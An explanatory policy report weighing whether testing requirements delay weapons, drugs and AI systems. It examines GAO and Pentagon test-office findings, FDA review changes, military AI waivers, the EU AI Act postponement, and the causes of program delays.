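The Pentagon's policies include some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely omit them for the standard route and the middle-tier pathway, which receive most of the money. GAO therefore made 13 recommendations. In twelve, it asked the Pentagon as a whole, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy each to require testers' input into acquisition strategies, iterative test plans that use digital twins, and user agreements. In the thirteenth, it asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to make programs obtain and use the testers' input.

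The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, including all those for the Army and the Air Force, and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected user agreements because its policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators. The agreement may be weaker than it looks. The Air Force said its existing policy already satisfied two of the recommendations it accepted, but GAO disagreed. The Navy wants to wait for new Pentagon-wide policy before changing its own.

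The Pentagon also asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings, and GAO gave no figures. This weakens the case, because the practices come from commercial companies and may save less time on a warship than on a commercial product. Some military examples are encouraging. O'Toole said that testers of the AIM-120D, an air-to-air missile, shortened the schedule by planning shots that served both developmental and operational testing. The Tomahawk missile program kept checking a computer model against live flights until it could rely on the model for some of the evaluation, and so needed less flight time. But faster testing may require more testers, at least at first. O'Toole also said that rapid rounds of testing and fixing were straining test organizations that lacked the staff for them.

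The Defense Science Board went further in 2024 and called for continuous testing. Under its proposals, testing would begin during research, before a formal program exists, so that later testers could use the results instead of repeating the work. It would continue after delivery, with data from training and operations. Programs would automate as many tests as possible. They would also separate safety-critical software from the rest, so that developers could update the rest quickly while the critical parts went through heavier testing. Kessel Run, an Air Force project that makes software for planning air operations, already has testers on its teams and delivers new software about once a week on average. It sometimes releases software before formal testing is complete and adds the bugs users find to its list of fixes.

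The board did not expect computers to replace live tests. The Navy used a physical trial to learn how the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* would withstand nearby explosions because a simulation would have cost about three times as much. Better test ranges would also be expensive. The board found a backlog of about $6.5 billion in construction projects for test facilities, which would take 65 years to clear at $100 million a year. Waiving tests would not reduce that backlog, although it would reduce demand for the ranges.

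The board also considered merging the offices that oversee testing. It concluded that a merger was unlikely to make testing faster and would sacrifice the independence of operational testing. Nine months later Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025), an essay sympathetic to the order, presents it as a way to reduce friction and return the office to its core legal duties. The board's conclusion does not directly refute this view, because the board had studied mergers rather than staff cuts.

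Bringing testers in early can weaken their independence, because someone who helped plan a weapon may be reluctant to fail it. The board's answer is to keep the roles separate, with developmental testers working closely with the program and operational testers grading the result.

Special operations forces save time by having the eventual users do the testing. James Geurts, a former acquisition chief at Special Operations Command, said at the conference Luckenbaugh covered that the command's "secret" was doing the steps in parallel, not faster contracting. The squadron that will deploy with the equipment runs the operational test, trains during it, works out what it needs and then deploys. These testers have a strong reason to be strict, since their lives may depend on the equipment. The method would be harder to copy for a vehicle that dozens of brigades will use, because most of them won't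 have taken part in the test. The Defense Science Board proposes a looser version, in which operational tests help the services improve training for everyone else.

### Cheaper proof for software

Faster testing may save more time in software. An ordinary test runs a program on particular inputs, so it can miss faults that other inputs would trigger. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input in a stated range. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this. An AI system can write the proof, and a small, separate proof checker rejects it if any step is wrong, so the AI's mistakes do little harm.

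Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports results from October 2026. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in 239 of these test programs.

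The proofs assume a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. They do not cover larger inputs, parts of a library that the test programs never reach, or faults in a real chip. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For example, such a proof could show that the veterans' claims website is free of some security holes, but not that it pays the right benefits. It also would not help with a drug's side effects or a radar's performance in rain.

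Within those limits, proofs reduce the conflict between speed and independence. Even a developer who wants the system to pass can supply the proof, because anyone can run the checker on it. The developer's interest can still affect the choice of which property to prove, so an outsider should review that choice.

### Where the three positions part

One can accept parts of all three positions, as Christie did with the two replies. But they imply different results if governments cut tests. Evidence can settle much of the disagreement, although who ought to pay is also a question of fairness.

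| Disputed point | Cut the requirements | Tests are the messenger | Reorganize the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the stall? | Testing, review and certification | Immature technology and unrealistic plans | Late involvement of testers, repeated work, and poor access to data and ranges |
| What happens when tests are cut? | Users get useful products sooner, with faults that developers can fix | The same faults appear later, when repairs cost more | Programs lose early warnings, and the causes of slow testing remain |
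| Can field data replace tests? | Often, if developers correct faults quickly | No, because users meet serious faults before anyone has looked for them | Only in part; field data should add to earlier tests |
| Who pays? | Patients and soldiers pay for delay by going without | Users pay for missing tests with injuries, and taxpayers with repairs | Programs pay more at the start for testers, data and models, and hope to save later |

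## How the argument becomes lighter requirements

Governments seldom follow Peltzman's advice and repeal a testing law. They usually keep the law but change how it works, for instance by giving reviewers a deadline, accepting one trial instead of two, or cutting the staff who check the results. They nearly always justify these changes by saying that useful products are waiting. Some of the changes shorten the wait without changing the evidence, others reduce the evidence gathered, and a few only make the results harder for outsiders to see.

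### Shorter deadlines

In the early 1990s the FDA commonly took around two years to review a new drug, partly because it had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the agency fees, and the agency spends the money on more staff. In return, the FDA accepted targets that by 1997 required it to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications, which are for drugs that promise a real advance, within six. The standard target later fell to ten months.

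The law shortened review time without changing the standard of proof. It did so by paying for more reviewers, whereas the Pentagon has tried to speed things up by cutting the number of testers. Refusing a drug counts as a decision, so a reviewer who isn't convinced can still meet the target. But reviewers may look less carefully as a deadline approaches, and researchers disagree about whether drugs approved close to the deadline have caused more harm. Companies also gained some influence, because the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry that pays the fees.

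In June 2025 the FDA, then under commissioner Marty Makary, announced much faster decisions for selected drugs. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a company with a "national priority voucher" could expect a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, which included large unmet medical needs but also affordability and moving production to the United States. The legal standards for approval stayed the same.

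Some of the speed came from starting earlier. Voucher holders could submit parts of an application as they finished them, so reviewers could read laboratory data before the last trial results arrived. This resembles GAO's advice to involve weapons testers early, and it doesn't reduce the evidence reviewers get. The rest has to come from putting more people on each drug or reviewing it less thoroughly. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, thought the schedule was too short for a thorough review and called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from a professional society for regulatory staff.

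The selection of drugs caused more trouble than the deadline. Critics suspected that the FDA was favoring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. Newsday reports that George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's drug director, declined to sign off on approvals under the program because of questions about its legality. Agency leaders were also calling companies directly to offer vouchers, and staff did not know how to award one to a company that hadn't applied. By January 2026 the program faced growing scrutiny from Congress and the medical establishment, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

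Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, noted in June that nearly every seat on the council reviewing voucher drugs was vacant or held by an acting official, and that a new commissioner might disband the program. On November 12 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is continuing while the agency studies comments from a public hearing.

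By then the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Patients benefit from faster reviews, although the trials beforehand take years. The voucher also doesn't explain every quick approval. One of the 12, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, was approved about as quickly as breakthrough cancer drugs usually are under the FDA's older fast-track arrangements.

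### A lower threshold of evidence

Makary also changed how much evidence the FDA asks for. For decades the agency normally wanted two pivotal trials, the large trials on which an approval rests. On February 18, 2026, Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would now be the default. The company should add "confirmatory" evidence, which can be data on how the drug works, results for a related disease or animal experiments, according to BioSpace's *It's Official*. The two officials justified the change by saying it will reduce companies' costs and "speed drugs to market", as quoted in BioCentury's *FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026).

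Requiring a second trial screens out more useless drugs, but it also rejects more good ones. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance, or one in 40, of appearing to work in a single trial. Its chance of appearing to work in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. If each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, a good drug has only an 81 percent chance of passing both.

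Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach this stage and that 600 of them work. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Effective drugs that pass (of 600) | Useless drugs that pass (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 540 | 10 |
| Two trials | 486 | Fewer than 1 |

In this example, the one-trial rule approves 54 more effective drugs and lets through about ten useless ones, which many patients would consider a good trade. But if only 100 of the 1,000 drugs worked, the rule would approve nine more effective drugs and let through about 22 useless ones. So the case for a single trial is strongest when most drugs that reach this stage work.

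The calculation leaves out some advantages of a second trial. If the first trial enrolled unusual patients or measured the wrong thing, the second may reveal it. A second trial also adds patients, which makes an uncommon side effect more likely to turn up. The confirmatory evidence can partly make up for losing these advantages, and the FDA could also demand a more convincing result from the single trial.

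Companies often run their two pivotal trials at the same time, so dropping one makes development cheaper but may not make it much shorter. The rule is also a smaller change than it sounds. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that Congress allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence in 1997. BioCentury likewise suggests that the two officials are treating an existing practice as new, and doubts that the policy will produce the surge in drug development that Makary predicted.

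It is unclear how long the policy will last. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, objected that Makary and Prasad had announced it in an opinion article instead of a regulation or formal guidance, and asked whether it would mean anything after they left. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials also had concerns about how the agency had developed and announced it. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports that in July 2026 the acting head of the agency said certain policies from two of Makary's articles were not official. The one-trial article was not one of the two, so the default appears to stand. But a company planning a trial that will take years can't be sure that the next commissioner will accept just one, and may decide to run two anyway, in which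 case the policy saves nothing.

### Waivers for military AI

A waiver sets a requirement aside in a particular case and leaves it in force otherwise. The law on live-fire testing has long allowed waivers, but the Secretary of Defense must justify each one to Congress. Hegseth has created a much easier waiver procedure for military AI.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy as a memorandum on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum lists test and evaluation, certification and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. Hegseth orders the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants new commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers.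 He argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

The board's power depends on how much testing the statutes require, and the December 2025 exemption reduced that requirement for new software programs. Any operational testing the department still wants for those programs is probably a matter of its own policy, which the board can waive.

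Some of what Hegseth wants would not reduce the evidence from testing. He asks for "reciprocity" in authorizations to operate, which means one part of the department accepts a security authorization that another part has granted. This saves assessors from repeating work, and is hard to object to if both parts use the system in the same way. The 30-day rule is riskier. A new version of a model can behave differently from the old one, so earlier tests are only a partial guide. The rule simply shortens the wait if testers can finish within 30 days, but if they can't, either the department misses its deadline or soldiers get the model before the results are in.

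The main objection to the memorandum is that Hegseth assumes a trade-off between speed and oversight and then makes oversight negotiable. Programs normally have to test unless someone can justify an exception, but a standing board whose job is to remove barriers may make testers justify the test instead. The memorandum doesn't require the board to hear from testers or publish its waivers. Hegseth also wants AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", so suppliers can no longer rule out uses they consider unsafe, and government officials have to manage that risk themselves. Meanwhile, layoffs, buyouts and retirements are shrinking the staff who would manage it.

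Hegseth wants the results of faster deployment measured by speed of deployment, how much people use a system and its effect on missions. A system could score well on the first two measures while giving soldiers wrong answers.

The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. It plans to run language models on warships, where they must keep working even if an enemy cuts communications. But a ship that has lost contact can't send data to the developers or receive a corrected version. Using data from the field to improve the models, the usual substitute for earlier testing, therefore works worst in the conditions the Navy is buying them for.

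President Trump's own instructions are more cautious. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), from June, also criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and calls for the newest models "without delay". Yet it requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, using "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Standard methods and a range could shorten delays without reducing the evidence, because testers would not have to invent a method for each system or wait for somewhere to test it.

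A presidential directive outranks a secretary's memorandum, so the board presumably can't abolish testing of military AI. But NSPM-11 sets no minimum amount of testing and no passing score. An official could follow both documents by testing a model briefly and waiving the rest.

The department also needs people to do this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examines the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which oversees the safety and trustworthiness of military AI, or "Responsible AI". The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. That month, the office had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August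 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases the respondents said no requirements for the project matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). We can't conclude much about the other 368 projects from these ten. Hegseth's strategy didn't cause the council's lapse, which began more than a year before it. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage.

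The office's place in the hierarchy may matter more. Until August 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Officer reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The department then had the officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who now runs the Barrier Removal Board. This means the officer responsible for safe AI works for someone whose job includes removing obstacles to AI. The department had argued for Responsible AI on the grounds that commanders adopt systems faster when they trust them. If that is right, weak oversight could slow adoption.

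### An exempt pathway

A program on the middle-tier pathway can skip some standard steps without a waiver. The pathway lies outside the formal mandate of the Pentagon test office, according to Military Times (2026). Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110.

The others get no check from anyone outside the service that is buying the weapon, though they may still go through tests, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testers. The test office's "action officers", who follow individual programs, told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO does not present this as an established practice. A program manager can have good reasons for choosing the pathway, such as wanting soldiers to try a cheap drone before its technology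 is out of date.

The Army's new rifle, the XM7, is a harder case. The Army has been issuing limited numbers under rapid-fielding rules. In mid-2025 the test office stopped overseeing the rifle's operational testing and kept only live-fire oversight, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025). Greg Williams, who directs the Center for Defense Information, called this "by far the most alarming omission". Firing at a target doesn't show how well a rifle works in mud, heat and cold, or how soldiers have to change their tactics. The M16's failure in combat in Vietnam, after too little testing, was one of Congress's reasons for creating the test office. Army testers will still field-test the XM7, so the change removes the outside check but may not remove any tests.

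### A smaller test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink, and two months later it stopped overseeing the XM7's operational testing. He told the office to eliminate work the law did not require, ended its contractor support within seven days and predicted savings of $300 million a year. Published figures for the staff cut range from about half to three quarters, mainly because they count different things.

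| Before | After | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 30 | Authorized civilian positions, in press accounts of GAO's report |
| 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 | Authorized civilian positions in GAO's breakdown by unit |
| 94 | 46 | Employees before; 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader after (Defense-Aerospace) |

The reduction from 126 positions to 30 is a cut of 76 percent. But 20 of the 126 were vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the cut from the 106 filled positions is 72 percent. The reduction from 94 people to 46 is 51 percent, which fits early reports that the office had lost "more than 50%". An August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 74 percent, close to the 72 and 76 percent figures. GAO's breakdown probably starts from 89 because it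 omits units that the reorganization abolished. The 45 positions in January 2026 are all civilian, so they are a partial recovery from 30, not the 30 civilians and 15 military staff of the original plan.

The office also oversees fewer programs. GAO counts 265 on the office's list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The public version of the list, which is shorter perhaps because it leaves out some classified programs, fell from 251 to 152. Some programs came off the list for reasons other than the cuts. They had finished testing, merged or ended, or the office had decided that it no longer needed to watch them.

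The remaining action officers told GAO that they had more programs to follow, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor's work stopped. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO has not identified such a weapon, but one year is a short time to find one.

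The cut is unlikely to make weapons arrive sooner. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but did not measure any time saved. For major programs, the director must still approve test plans and report on the results. If fewer people read the same plans and write the same reports, programs could wait longer for approvals and reports. The surest way to avoid that wait is to oversee fewer programs or examine each one less closely, but then the cut reduces the evidence.

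Hegseth defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade makes sense if the acquisition risk is wasted money, for example on a prototype that fails. But missing a fault that a test would have found increases operational risk, because soldiers then face that fault in operation.

### Postponement

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get credit. Developers must, among other things, manage the risks, document how the system works and show that it is accurate enough. Most of these requirements were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European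 Parliament and the member states had to agree to the change.

The Commission's reason for postponement was that the technical standards were late. This is a fair reason, since companies can waste a lot of effort guessing what a future standard will require. But postponement speeds up only the systems that would have missed the original date. Developers who would have met it can put off gathering the evidence, and their customers don't get the product any sooner.

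The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers significantly change the design. A later start date therefore means more systems may never have to meet the requirements.

### Withdrawn results

On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Opening the collection there now requires an access card that the department issues to its own personnel and some contractors. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

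The concern has some basis, because AI does make it much easier to combine scattered facts. But these reports were unclassified and had been public for years, so any serious adversary presumably has copies. POGO found that on August 17 the files were still on the same website for anyone who knew their addresses, and it has published its own archive. Removing the links mainly inconveniences journalists, voters and congressional staff. Withholding future reports would keep more information from adversaries, but also from everyone else.

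It may also be illegal. One law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no special handling, and another requires the department to post such reports on a public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to restore them.

The department had taken the same reports offline before, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Christie, who ran the office at the time, described the thinking as "why advertise that our weapons don't work" and favored putting the reports back online. Breaking Defense (2022) found that the office withheld details on 22 programs from its public report in January 2022.

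Hiding a report does not bring a weapon to troops any sooner, and it makes the other changes harder to judge. If future reports are secret, outsiders won't be able to compare the faults the office found before the staff cuts with those it finds afterwards.

The FDA may be moving in the same direction. It appears to have paused publication of its "complete response letters", which tell a company why the agency is not approving its drug (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). When the letters are not published, patients and investors have to rely largely on the company's own explanation.

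## What delays weapons programs

Critics of weapons testing seldom measure how long it delays programs. The Pentagon test office, which they often blame, tried to do so in 2014, when it reviewed the histories of 115 late programs and listed the causes of each delay.

### The test office's count

DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 of the 320 programs then on the office's oversight list. Each had slipped by about six months or more and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. The report leaves out a few programs that met these criteria but whose details were secret. The longest delay was 15 years, and some of the programs were cancelled.

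The analysts coded each program for five causes of delay. The table combines two of them, faults found in developmental testing and faults found in operational testing. Most programs had several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | What it covers | Programs | Share of the 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found in testing | Problems with the weapon that the program had to deal with before moving on | 87 | 76% |
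| Programmatic problems | Funding, scheduling and management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software and integration | Late or poor-quality production, unfinished software, parts that don't work together | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in conducting tests | Missing test resources, faulty instruments, badly run tests | 26 | 23% |

Of the 87 programs with faults, 38 had them only in developmental testing, 17 only in operational testing and 32 in both. So in 49 programs, testers were still finding important faults at the operational stage, when production has usually started. All 26 programs with test-conduct problems had at least one other cause of delay. The office called the idea that testing causes delays a "common misperception".

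In about 20 of the 26 programs that had problems conducting tests, the testers lacked something they needed, such as a target, a ship, a range or a unit of troops. The Navy had these problems most often, in 16 of its 43 programs (37 percent), compared with 10 of the other 72 (14 percent). A realistic test at sea needs crews and ships from the fleet, which also have other duties.

Testers of the Miniature Air Launched Decoy, a small missile that imitates an aircraft to fool enemy radar, waited more than two months for their data. An earlier version of DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* explains that only one American range had the electronic warfare environment the decoy needed. That range had too few qualified staff, and other tests and training exercises were competing for it. A second range would have shortened the delay, and so would dropping the operational test. But the test found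 two kinds of failure that, according to DOT&E, nobody would otherwise have discovered until the first day of combat.

### One program with all five causes

The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is a ground-based system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Under the 1995 plan, the Army would have received it in fiscal 2002. It received the first two units ten years later.

In early flight tests the THAAD interceptor failed six times in a row, each time in a different way. The causes included a contaminated battery, a connector that did not detach, and a software error. These failures account for two of the codes: manufacturing and software problems, and faults found in developmental testing. The next two flights succeeded, but the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer shifted the program to redesigning the missile, and flight tests stopped for five years. During that pause the Secretary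 of Defense exempted THAAD from the formal milestones that other programs had to pass.

Flight tests resumed in fiscal 2006 and mostly went well, but the program then ran short of target missiles for THAAD to shoot at. The targets were difficult to build and underfunded, and two failed, which prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009. The lack of working targets was the test-conduct problem, while the underfunding and the restructured schedule both fit the programmatic code. Finally, operational testing found unreliable launchers and inaccuracies in a radar component. The Army accepted the system on conditions that the program expected to finish meeting in 2018.

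The dates suggest that the shortage of targets delayed THAAD much less than the six failed interceptors did, although the coding counts the two equally. The 2006 schedule already had the Army receiving THAAD in fiscal 2010, so eight of the ten years of delay had accumulated before the targets became a problem. The shortage can explain at most the last two years, and the program spent part of that time fixing faults found in ground tests.

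### How far to trust the count

The THAAD example shows a general weakness of the study. It counts causes of delay without weighting them by months. But it gives a rounded length for every delay, which is enough to set an upper limit on the effect of test-conduct problems. The 115 delays total about 425 years, and the 26 programs with test-conduct problems account for about 75. Even if missing ranges and targets had caused every month of delay in those programs, which the study rules out, they would explain only 18 percent of the total. Those 26 programs also had shorter delays on average than the rest, 2.9 years compared with 3.9.

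This ceiling depends on how analysts coded the causes of delay, which took judgment, and the test office was a party to the dispute it was judging. DOT&E's *Testing Doesn't Cost* (2011) does credit an early version of the analysis to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. In December 2011, Gilmore, then the director of the test office, named one program in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* that was late solely because of a test. It was an Army system for tracking friendly and enemy forces, and the unit that was supposed to test it had been sent overseas. The 2014 study lists a second cause for that program's delay and describes tests that slipped repeatedly because the software wasn't ready. So the finding that test-conduct problems never delayed a program on their own depends on how one reads the history of a single program.

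The results also became less favorable to the testers as the sample grew. In December 2011, Gilmore counted problems conducting tests in 8 of 67 programs, or 12 percent, about half the share in 2014. The share of programs with faults found in testing fell from 84 percent in 2011 to 76 percent in 2014. The samples differ, so these changes don't necessarily mean that test ranges had become harder to book. But an office shading the results in its own favor would probably not have published them.

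A more serious problem is that the study left out the programs that were on time. Testers probably find faults in nearly every new weapon, including those that arrive on schedule. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much more common faults were in the late programs, or whether the on-time programs had better access to test ranges.

The study also measures delay against each program's own schedule. A program that planned two years of testing and took two years counts as on time, but advocates of lighter testing want to shorten those two years. The test office has good evidence that running the tests seldom makes programs much later than planned, but this evidence doesn't show whether the planned tests were longer than necessary.

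Finally, a late full-rate production decision does not always delay the weapon itself. The longest delay on the list was 15 years, for the Patriot PAC-3 air defense system, which never got its full-rate decision in that time. The Army kept buying the missiles and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003. The full-rate decision for the MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.

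### What the buyers found

Many of the complaints about testing came from the officials who buy weapons, so they had reason to find it at fault. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, appointed a team to investigate whether testers were imposing undue requirements, costs and delays. The team interviewed senior officials responsible for managing programs and for testing. It found "no significant evidence" that testers typically impose these, according to *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011), an Office of the Secretary of Defense memorandum that Carter and Gilmore both signed.

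This support is valuable because it comes from the side that might have gained from blaming the tests. But the team relied on interviews, and the word "typically" allows exceptions. The figures in the memorandum come from the test office. Of 40 late programs, 7 had lost some time to the tests themselves, and testing was not the main cause of delay in any of them.

Carter and Gilmore also pointed out that programs' budgets and contracts are often too inflexible to deal with faults. An engineer may know how to repair a radio within weeks, but the manager must first find the money and change the contract. The test office cannot use its coding to distinguish time spent fixing a fault from time spent waiting for money or a contract change, so some of the delay it attributes to faults may be a budget problem.

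Managers also resent operational testing partly because of when they have to pay for it. Gilmore looked at 78 programs and found that this testing added an average of 0.65 percent to the cost of acquiring a weapon. But the bill comes near the end of development, when the manager has little money or time left, and it can take a large share of that year's budget.

Testing also seems to be a minor cause of program cancellations. The Army canceled 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010. A review for the Secretary of the Army listed causes including unconstrained requirements, weak analysis of trade-offs and the loss of experienced staff. Gilmore notes that the review did not list testing.

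### Were some of the tests excessive?

Some tests may be very burdensome even if the average test is not. In 2015 GAO looked for such cases by asking the military services which programs had been in serious disputes with the test office. The services named 42 of the 454 programs the office had overseen from fiscal 2010 to 2014, or 9 percent. GAO examined ten of the 42 that it considered among the most significant and found considerable effects on cost or schedule in three.

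Two of these were mainly about money. The test office wanted the Navy to fire missiles at an unmanned ship carrying the new destroyer's radar and combat system, because firing at a crewed ship at close range would be too dangerous. Estimates of the extra cost ranged from $320 million to $470 million, though the office thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. For the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon spent about $491 million on equipment to simulate up-to-date enemy defenses. Other aircraft could also use that equipment.

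The Navy wanted to move the explosion trial from the *Gerald R. Ford* to the next carrier. Testing the *Ford* first could have delayed its deployment by one to six months, but if the trial had been moved, the Navy would have waited another five to seven years to learn whether the new class of carriers had weaknesses it could still fix while building the later ships.

GAO found that the test office had valid concerns in all ten cases. The services said some of the tests did more than was necessary or were unrealistic given the resources available. One such dispute was over the Joint Assault Bridge, an armored vehicle that lays a bridge for tanks. The Army proposed laying the bridge and picking it up again 36 times, the test office wanted at least 65, and they settled on at least 66.

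If the bridge works in all 36 rounds, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it works in all 66, that upper limit drops to a little over 4 percent. Neither side was being unreasonable, because whether this is worth 30 more rounds depends on how costly they are and what happens to a tank crew when the bridge fails.

Sometimes the requirement was the problem. The Air Force wanted a new long-range radar to run for an average of 720 hours between critical failures. The test office objected that this was poorly justified and probably unachievable, and the Air Force lowered it to 495 hours, which was still enough to keep the radar available as often as needed. Under the old requirement, a useful radar might have failed its test. Some of the 87 programs with faults may have had the same problem, but others plainly had worse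 ones. The Army's Ground Mobile Radio, for example, was supposed to run for 1,200 hours between essential failures and ran for about ten.

GAO's review may miss some excessive testing, because a manager who gives in to an unnecessary demand has no dispute to report. GAO also warns against generalizing from the ten cases. But it deliberately picked some of the worst disputes, so the other 32 probably did less damage.

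Neither study pays enough attention to review time. The test office approved 620 test plans in those five years and formally rejected only 14 documents, but the services complained about how long approval could take. By DOT&E's own account, coordinating an update to a program's main test plan took about six months on average. Managers can do other work in the meantime, so the wait may delay a program by less than six months. But the 2014 study has no category for time spent waiting for the test office's approval, the delay its critics would most want to know about.

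### Slower programs and a disappointing shortcut

Weapons have not arrived faster since these studies. In December 2025 GAO reported that 79 major programs were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. The Pentagon had rewritten its acquisition policy in January 2020 to emphasize speed. The two groups contain different weapons, so the comparison is rough.

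GAO was referring to these delays when it called testing the "canary in the coal mine". But it also criticizes traditional testing, which reveals problems but does little to speed up development.

The July 2026 edition of GAO's annual assessment puts the average time to delivery at just over 12 years, which is probably too low because it leaves out six programs with no new delivery date. Programs attributed their latest delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other things. Three programs had ended or were expected to end after years of development: the M-10 Booker combat vehicle, the Constellation frigate and OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites. GAO attributes all three endings to development problems the programs could not overcome. OCX had taken 13 years and more than $7 billion. It was already nearly five years late in the 2014 study, for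 reasons other than problems in conducting tests.

The middle-tier pathway is a more direct check on the argument for lighter requirements because its programs skip many of the required steps. If those steps were the main cause of delay, these programs should deliver sooner. GAO finds growing evidence that they are "not delivering fieldable capabilities faster". Of 40 programs that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, which generally means that nobody had yet demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. GAO had raised the same concern in its 2025 assessment.

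A new engine for the B-52 bomber began on the middle-tier pathway, moved to the standard route, and should provide its first capability 14 years after it started. The F-15EX fighter entered the pathway with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is an updated version of an aircraft that has been flying since the 1970s, so it would probably have been quick on any route. GAO did not compare middle-tier programs with similar ones on the standard route, so the pathway may have saved some of them time, but clearly not enough to make up for technology that wasn't ready.

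### Prototypes that nobody has bought

All of these studies cover only programs that the Pentagon had already decided to pursue. The valley of death also includes small firms' prototypes that worked in a demonstration but have no buyer, and the percentages above don't apply to them.

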